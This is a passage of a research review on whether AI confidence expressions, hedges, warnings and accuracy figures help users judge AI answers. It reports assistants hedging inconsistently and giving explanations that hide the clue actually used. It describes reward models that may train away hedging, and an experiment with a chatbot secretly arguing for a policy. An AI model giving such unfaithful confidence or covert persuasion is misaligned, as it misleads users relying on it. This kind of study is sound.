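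The last column is more worrying for anyone who hopes to use hedging as a warning. Gemini's and Meditron3's answers were hedged more often for real drugs than for invented ones, and OLMo's were hedged about equally often for both. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed most of the invented drugs and wasted time on real ones.

The explanations were no more revealing. In a multiple-choice version, Meditron3 picked the definition that matched the ending for 42 of 70 invented names. The ending was the only real clue, but Meditron3's explanation mentioned it in only two of those 42 cases.

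The way developers train assistants may be part of the reason. They often use a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and train the assistant to score well on it. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which reward models scored plain statements above confidently worded ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. An assistant trained this way would learn to stop hedging, even when its answer was uncertain.

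### Self-reports, measured error rates and fixed dictionaries

A model's stated confidence comes from the same system that produced the answer and is not checked against the facts. Measuring an error rate requires somebody to mark the answers. In the worked example, the assistant's stated confidence implied 22 mistakes in 100 answers, but marking found 33. Measuring calibration error requires the same marking, so a deployer that advertises well-calibrated confidence must already have measured an error rate and could publish that too.

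The deployer in the example could also use marked answers to correct the assistant's stated confidence, printing "75%" wherever the assistant gives 90% and "55%" wherever it gives 60%. Duan and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o's confidence phrases on two sets of maths problems and one of medical exam questions. Adjusting the phrases' values to match the observed accuracy cut the average calibration error from 0.13 to 0.03 on questions held back for testing. Such a correction probably won't hold if the language, role or subject changes, since calibration varied so much with each, or if the model is replaced by a new version.

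Fixed definitions for confidence terms would be simpler, but they would repeat the mistake made in medicine leaflets. If "very likely" always meant that, say, 90 to 99% of such answers are right, users would probably still read it in its everyday sense, as patients do with "common".

It would also be worse than the leaflets in that a drug company counts the people who had a headache before it prints "common", whereas a model writes "very likely" without anyone having counted how often it is right. When Duan and colleagues used the human readings to convert GPT-4o's words into numbers on school maths problems, the AUROC was 0.41, so the words were worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Values fitted to GPT-4o's own answers raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

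Models do share some habits. Duan and colleagues tested values fitted to one model on others and got AUROC scores of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions, but they conclude that the differences are too large for a universal table. To use words honestly, a deployer would have to count how often answers with each word were right, for its own model and in every language it offers, and it could then print those numbers instead of the words.

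## Experiments that show users a confidence level for each answer

A confidence figure that matches an assistant's real error rate is useful only if people read it correctly and act on it. To test whether they do, researchers show people an AI system's answers with different expressions of confidence. Some studies measure how likely participants think it is that an answer is right, and others measure whether they accept the answer or look it up.

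### What users infer from an ordinary explanation

Without a confidence figure, users have to judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, with a journal version in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured the model's own confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to participants.

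The table compares the models' confidence with participants' estimates. "Matched wording" refers to a second experiment, in which the explanations expressed different degrees of confidence.

| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
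| | GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| | PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' token probabilities did much better on the same questions. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey. On the exam questions, people mostly trusted the answers too much, whereas leaflet readers err in the opposite direction by expecting more harm than the numbers justify.

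Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Participants who expected its usual performance would have seemed overconfident. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

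In the second experiment, 179 participants read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations were long, short, or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

The wording and length of the explanations both strongly affected people's estimates. People trusted longer explanations more, but they were no better at spotting wrong answers with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the briefest (0.57). A deployer could therefore make its assistant seem more reliable just by making its answers longer.

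The "matched wording" results are partly a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, then kept only the estimates where the two agreed. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as matching confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" as matching 65% to 75%, and "sure" as matching anything higher. They chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the results look better than they should. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the GPT-3.5 results were still better than with ordinary explanations.

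The instructions also changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. To produce an unsure explanation, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered A to one physics question, but its short unsure explanation ended with "The correct answer is [D]." Anyone who doubted that answer may have been reacting to the contradiction.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's original answers to those questions had been right 39% of the time. Users who can search the web might benefit more.

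All three models are now old. People probably react to "I am not sure" similarly whichever model writes it, but the gap between a model's confidence and users' estimates could have changed.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw responses from a fictional AI search engine with either no hedges, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", or impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

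People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedging. The improvement seems to have come from less overreliance, although they still accepted some wrong answers. The impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were weaker and could have been due to chance. This difference is not strong evidence that the first person works better, since a slightly smaller effect can miss statistical significance.

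Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so users could not tell from a hedge which answers to doubt. The hedges could only make users warier in general. That wariness helps when many answers are wrong, but with an assistant that is nearly always right, it might lead users to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with a simulated trivia task in which different phrases introduced the answers.

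| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 responses. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be four people, but the difference between "not sure, maybe" and "certain" is far too large to be chance. The task did not use real AI answers, so people may have had little except the phrase to judge by.

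### Labels, percentages and bubbles

By far the largest of these experiments found much smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) at the University of Copenhagen and Meta recruited 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The user in the screenshot asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block would accelerate, or what dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol to take. The chatbot's answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

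The screenshot showed one of six things with the answer:

- no indicator
- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label
- the same information in a more noticeable chat bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence that either expressed confidence or advised the user to double-check

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Among those who saw some indication of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence indicator and the answer's correctness therefore had similarly small effects on people's ratings. Low-confidence answers, some marked "30%", still averaged above the middle of the scale.

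The displays differed little from one another. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with confidence labels or source icons than with percentages. These comparisons are little help in judging which display works best, because each confidence display's average combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. A good display should raise trust when confidence is high and lower it when confidence is low, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test is whether the gap between high and low confidence was wider for some displays. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in that gap for perceived accuracy.

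The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right and asked them to rate the chatbot again. The differences between displays disappeared, which is not surprising, because people who know whether an answer is right don't need a confidence level to judge it. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by about 0.5 points after a right answer and fell by about 1.4 after a wrong one. Users rarely learn straight away whether an answer is right, so the ratings before the reveal are more relevant to a deployer.

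Trust fell especially sharply when a high-confidence answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be better. But a deliberately low confidence level is also badly calibrated and would encourage users to check answers that are right.

The experiment may have understated the effect of the displays, because participants saw a single screenshot, could not click on anything, and had no decision to make. It measured opinions, so it can't show whether a label would have stopped anyone from taking the wrong dose.

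### What people think "85% confident" means

The percentages may also have had little effect because people disagree about what they mean. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups with confidence labels and percentages. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but understood confidence in conflicting ways. The table applies their interpretations to an imaginary answer with 20 statements.

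| Interpretation of "85% confident" | What it would mean for the answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 85 in 100 answers like this one are right |
| The share of the answer that is right | 17 statements are right and 3 are wrong |
| The share of the answer that comes from the cited source | 17 statements come from the source, which may itself be wrong |
| A sign that the AI has already checked | The user doesn't need to check |

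Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already verified its answer will probably check less than someone who reads the phrase as a 15% chance of error. Interviews with eight young Americans can't show how common each interpretation is, but they show that the phrase is ambiguous.

A user can't tell from "85% confident" what is being counted. Medicine leaflets mostly avoid this problem. A reader of "6 in 100 people get a headache" may overestimate the risk, but knows that the number counts people with headaches. Most of the interviewees preferred a percentage to "high confidence" because percentages look more precise, but some pointed out that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how it was calculated. One said they would want the figure to be 100% for a question about their own health, which no deployer could honestly promise.

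In the same project, a survey of 1,000 US AI users found that 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% thought so for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked online or read the chatbot's sources.

### A frequency display for skin images

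In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested whether a clearer description of the number would help. They recruited 50 people with an average age of 26 and no training in diagnosing skin cancer. After learning the warning signs, participants judged 15 photographs, three of melanoma and 12 of harmless moles.

For each photograph, participants decided whether it showed cancer, then saw the AI's verdict and decided again. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and it was right about 12 of the 15. Each participant saw one of four displays throughout:

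- the verdict alone
- the raw confidence, such as "AI Confidence: 82"
- the calibrated confidence, adjusted to match the AI's accuracy more closely, such as "AI Confidence: 72"
- the calibrated confidence as a frequency, which for the same image stated that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that "51 out of the 72 would actually be benign"

Participants' first answers disagreed with the AI in 375 of 750 cases, and they switched to the AI's answer in 200 of those. Participants who used the confidence figure should have switched more often when it was high, but only the group with the frequency display did so. In the other groups, switching had no detectable relationship with the AI's confidence. The result is based on only 103 decisions by about 13 people, but the contrast between the groups was large.

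The odd calculation behind the frequency display may have contributed. If the AI's calibrated confidence is 72%, a simple display would show that 72 in 100 verdicts like this one are right. This display instead took 72% of 100 and then about 72% of the result, which gives 51. A hurried reader could conclude that the AI is right only half the time. The calculation also exaggerates differences in confidence. The final number would be about 90 at 95% confidence and 36 at 60%, so a 35-point gap becomes a 54-point gap. Participants may have followed the frequencies more closely partly because the numbers varied more. Cao and colleagues did not test the simpler wording.

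People who saw the frequency display also did not feel they understood the AI's confidence any better. On average they rated their understanding 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the raw percentage and 3.8 for the calibrated one.

None of the displays reduced overreliance. The table covers cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had first given the right answer.

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Share |
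|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 | 57% |

Chance could easily explain the differences, and the AI made only three mistakes in the experiment. In one of them, it called a melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had correctly identified it as cancer on their own. Anyone who followed the AI's confidence would have accepted that mistake. Any confidence display has this limit, because even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some mistakes with high confidence.

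Seeing the AI's verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 53% to 67%, but the AI alone scored 80%. Participants would have scored higher by accepting every verdict, although they could not have known that in advance.

### Confidence for each step or word

A single confidence figure can also hide that one part of an answer is reliable and another is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays with 192 people in the United States who had university degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four. They could follow links in the AI's response or search the web before deciding.

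One group saw no confidence information. A second saw one confidence score that the model had written for its whole response. A third saw a diagram that split the response into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. The fourth saw a heat map that coloured each word according to its token probability, with darker red for less certain words.

| Display | Accepted the AI's answer | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Right answers |
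|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One score | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Colour for each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

More detail did not make people more careful. People who saw the coloured words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no confidence information. People who saw the diagram searched the web less and clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without it. None of the displays improved accuracy, and people in every group accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers.

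Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But the scores in the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so people were replacing an independent check with more of the AI's own output. Their accuracy didn't fall noticeably, but the diagram didn't protect them any better against errors.

The experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also looked different and used figures from different sources. The researchers argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method. The coloured words may also have been misleading. Because token probabilities measure wording rather than truth, a false sentence in standard medical language could contain very little red and look safe.

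Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which is probably far more than most users would tolerate. People who see one error in 20 answers may soon stop looking at the confidence levels, and an experiment with eight questions would not detect that.

People can also say they trust an AI less and still rely on it just as much. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in an AI's answers about research papers with evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly. The study could have missed a modest effect because it had so few participants, and some of them had little time to edit the AI's answers.

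### Probabilities for every possible answer

On a multiple-choice question, an AI can show how it divides its confidence among the options. A user who sees 45% for A and 40% for B knows the AI nearly chose B. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested this display on two kinds of reasoning, with 20 people per group. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

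In the first test, people tried to identify the missing panel in visual puzzles. They got 25% right without help and between 54% and 61% with the AI's answer, depending on what else they saw. The group shown probabilities scored highest and corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for the group that read an AI-written explanation. Both differences could be due to chance. The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI systems, which may have made different mistakes.

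People did not seem to make full use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule that takes the AI's answer if its top two probabilities are far apart and keeps the person's answer otherwise. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who had seen those probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so the rule still needs a test on new ones.

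The second test used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

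The probabilities did not help here. People corrected slightly more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers, and they were less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The questions were chosen so that the AI got four in ten wrong, which may also have made the probabilities less well calibrated, because an answer marked 90% could be wrong much more often in this set than in ordinary use.

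The AI's explanations did far better, although Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations increased people's trust without helping them spot errors. The accuracy result is probably real because the gap is large, but Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so one of the two is probably misreported.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can also make people miss errors. Participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some its three most relevant passages, and some an AI-written explanation of the answer. Explanations made checking faster, but people who read them accepted more wrong answers. The passages also saved time, and people judged the answers about as accurately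 with them as with the full article.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a reader can notice a bad step in the AI's explanation. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the evidence was in the article, and participants read the explanation instead. The researchers had also instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Questions about medicine doses are more like the second task, because users can't work out the right dose by reasoning and have to look it up.

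## Experiments with general warnings and stated accuracy

A deployer can post a standing statement about an assistant's reliability instead of giving a confidence figure for each answer. The statement can be a general warning, an overall accuracy figure or a description of the questions the assistant tends to get wrong. More specific statements require more testing, and there is less research on whether they work with current assistants.

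### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on what people do when an AI assistant gives them a plausible but wrong answer. They separate three outcomes that many studies run together:

- scepticism, which means recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking
- verification, which means checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check reveals the mistake
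- reliance, which means letting the answer affect a decision

A warning can increase scepticism a lot but reduce overreliance very little. Suppose an AI assistant tells 100 people the same wrong dose. Without a warning, 40 of them doubt it, 20 check it and 16 find the mistake, so 84 act on the wrong dose. A warning makes another 20 people doubtful, but only five of those check and four find the mistake. Scepticism rises by half, from 40 people to 60, but overreliance falls only from 84 people to 80.

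Researchers rarely measure the steps between seeing a warning and relying on the AI. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. If a warning fails in a study that measures only reliance, researchers can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the mistake. Blanchard and colleagues cite one study of 77 people that recorded what users did on screen. Some of those who relied on the AI too much had hesitated over false information before accepting it.

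People can also reject a right answer without checking it, so researchers often measure "appropriate reliance", which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured it. Researchers' changes to the AI advice improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

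### General warnings

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to use, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They base this mainly on two studies, neither of which is conclusive.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) describes a trial with 186 medical students. For each of three short cases, the students chose between two possible diagnoses. They then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Some students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

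The title claims more than the trial can support. The confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of switching to more than two and a half times the odds, so the warning could have had a sizeable effect in either direction. Kıyak and colleagues also point out that the students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier experiments, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. And because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, a student who switched was not making a mistake, so the trial could measure reliance but not overreliance.

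In the other study, Spearing and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false information that an AI had written. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people came to trust AI less in general, but the false information influenced them about as much as before. In the invented example, too, scepticism changes but reliance hardly does.

Two other experiments had results more favorable to warnings. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a small invention and six a glaring one. In one case, the small invention changed "white" to "pale violet hue" and the glaring one changed it to neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated each answer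 from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and a rating of 1 or 2 for a false answer counted as spotting it.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Spotted, no warning | Spotted, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Small invention | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Glaring invention | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more suspicious of false answers without making them more suspicious of true ones. This is better than making them warier of every answer, but the effect was small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two thirds of the small fabrications. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they did not "like" or share them significantly less. The experiment probably overstates the warning's effect, because participants had to judge the accuracy of every answer, which users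 of an assistant have no particular reason to do.

The second experiment measured decisions. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

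One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth had to work out the recommended answer from an argument that never stated it. The table shows how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's on the logic questions.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
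|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice. The disclaimer was the only change that improved this ratio by more than chance would easily explain. Highlighting and implied answers made people follow less of both the wrong and the right advice, although the drop for right advice could have been due to chance. The disclaimer was also the simplest of the three and added the least reading time.

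This result is encouraging but fragile. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio twelve times, across the three changes, the two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and found one significant improvement (p = 0.04), which chance could easily produce in twelve comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars or make people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, which is an odd reading because the experiment measured behaviour and the warning came out best.

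The results may be mixed because a warning helps only when people can find the mistake themselves. A reader who pauses over an answer about neon green, or over a weak argument in a logic question, may notice the problem without looking anything up, but nobody can find the right number of sweets in a photograph of a jar by being more careful. If this explanation is right, a general warning will do little for a question about a medicine dose unless the user checks the dose elsewhere. No experiment has tested the explanation directly.

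The effect of a warning may also wear off. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes, a problem known as alarm fatigue, and suggest that such a disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw the disclaimer at most four times.

### An overall accuracy figure

An accuracy figure gives users more information than a warning does, but most of the research on such figures dates from before chatbots became popular. In those studies, participants decided whether to accept simple predictions made by programs.

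The best-known example is *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). It reports large randomised experiments on whether people without special training trust a program more when told it is more accurate, such as 90% instead of 70%. The stated figure was for accuracy on held-out data, which developers set aside for testing. Participants could then see how accurate the program was in practice. The researchers measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often they changed their own predictions to match the program's.

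People relied more on programs that the researchers described as more accurate. But *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), summarising earlier work, notes that such descriptions increase reliance only up to a point, and that seeing the system give correct recommendations increases it more.

This should worry a deployer that wants users to check more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also cites several earlier studies in which accuracy information increased reliance. That is useful for a good program that people distrust. But if people already trust an assistant, telling them it is "right 94% of the time" may lead them to check fewer answers, including fewer of the 6% that are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues warn that when a company promotes a tool as reliable, users may treat its output as already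 checked. An accuracy figure can be both a disclosure and an advertisement, depending on where it appears and whether it gives the share of right answers or wrong ones.

Explaining the figure better may not solve this. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) studied analogies as a way to explain a system's accuracy. An analogy might help someone understand how often a system is wrong, but like the percentage, it applies equally to every answer.

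An accuracy figure can also mislead people about their own chances of getting things right. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2026 trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. The AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers tested them alone. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. A deployer that printed "94.9% accurate" would be accurately describing the models, but users could reasonably expect the same accuracy when they used the models themselves.

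*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to different error rates in a generative tool. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group. Participants then read a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors, and bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They received $0.50 if they won the chance and the tool drew their diagram correctly.

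Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate could work out what a chance to use it was worth. At a 10% error rate, for example, that chance was worth 90% of $0.50, or $0.45.

| Error rate shown | Value of one use at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 30% | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People bid less when they had seen more errors, but their bids fell by only $0.06 between the first row and the last, while the value fell by $0.20. Bids may have been low partly because participants were cautious, or doubted that they could write good instructions themselves, as they had to. Those doubts don't easily explain why a fivefold increase in errors made so little difference to the bids. People seem to have treated the three tools as more alike than they were, much as leaflet readers give similar estimates for "rare" and "very rare".

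Anthis and colleagues can't separate the effect of the printed percentage from the effect of watching the tool fail, because every participant saw both. None of these experiments compared users of a current chatbot who were given an overall error rate, such as "6 in 100 answers are wrong", with users who were given no figure.

### Descriptions of where an assistant fails

Unlike an overall error rate, a description of an assistant's weak points can help users decide which answers to check. In the earlier example, where the overall error rate was 5.8%, 100 questions would include 90 easy ones, with an average of 1.8 errors in total, and 10 hard ones, with an average of 4. A user who knows only the overall rate and checks ten answers at random would find about 0.6 errors on average, while one who knows which questions are hard and checks those ten would find 4, or 69% of all the errors.

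The main evidence that people use such descriptions is a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave some participants short accounts of the patterns in an AI system's mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report that people who read these accounts found more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately in three domains. The study measured whether people found mistakes as well as whether they followed the AI, so it is better evidence on verification than most studies of warnings.

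Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of statement promising but say the evidence is limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared a risky subject with a safe one in the same experiment. Users who read that an assistant's medical answers are often wrong might check those answers more carefully than its recipes, but nobody has shown that they do.

Users also have to recognise that their own question belongs to the risky group, which is easy with a warning like "often wrong about doses for children" but not with one like "often wrong about complicated cases". A list of weak points might also make people careless about everything else. In the example, nearly a third of the errors are on easy questions.

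Users are unlikely to work out the weak points on their own. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even experts can struggle to tell which tasks an AI does badly. In the diagram experiment, some people saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex ones. The two groups' average bids for the tool were almost the same ($0.23 and $0.25). People may have missed the pattern, or they may have noticed it and still valued the tool equally.

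The most recent comparison of general and specific statements is about persuasion rather than errors. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in Britain discuss a policy with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 and secretly argued for the policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

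| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The warning "AI can make mistakes" may also fail if most users already know this.

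The comparison with error rates has limits. People who saw the instructions became less willing to believe the chatbot, but the experiment did not test whether they became better at telling its true claims from its false ones. The third notice also contained several pieces of information, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which one caused the effect.

### Whether experience can replace disclosure

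Someone who uses an assistant every day might learn how often it is wrong without any statement from the deployer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a series of experiments, the first three with psychology students. Each participant answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

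The table shows how often the AI persuaded the participant in that last conversation. "Feedback" means that participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust the AI that kept misleading them, though it still persuaded 61% of them in the first experiment. Without feedback, its track record made no detectable difference. Chance could explain why the 48% in the last row is higher than the 38%, so the difference doesn't show that people preferred the unreliable AI.

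The last conversation in the third experiment was also a hard test, because Jones and colleagues chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer in every group. The 38% measures how often people gave up a right answer when an AI with a perfect record argued for a wrong one. All the percentages for the third experiment are rates of overreliance, whereas in the first two experiments the AI was right in about half of the final conversations.

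The instructions in the first two experiments included a general warning that the adviser "may not always be correct" and advice to think critically. In the second experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 89% of participants. Everyone had read the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse without it, but the warning clearly wasn't enough.

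People in the second experiment rated the AI that was always right as making fewer false statements (3.0 on a seven-point scale) than the one that was always wrong (4.0). This slight change in scepticism did not change how much they relied on the AI. In the first four conversations, they also resisted false arguments more than true ones. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. But resisting the AI on one question did not make them resist it on the last.

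This may be partly because people spot mistakes mainly on subjects they feel sure about. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true arguments succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but about 1 point more often among people who were 50% confident. People usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, where they are worst at noticing its mistakes.

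Without feedback or a stated accuracy, people may judge an AI by whether it agrees with them. *To Err Is AI* (2024) cites a study by Lu and Yin in which people's reliance on a system depended on how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. Agreement is a useful clue if their confident beliefs are right, but someone who is confidently wrong will learn to distrust an AI that corrects them. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by making the AI agree with every participant, in every group, in two of the first four conversations. Users outside the laboratory still have the clue, so they may learn a little more than these students did.

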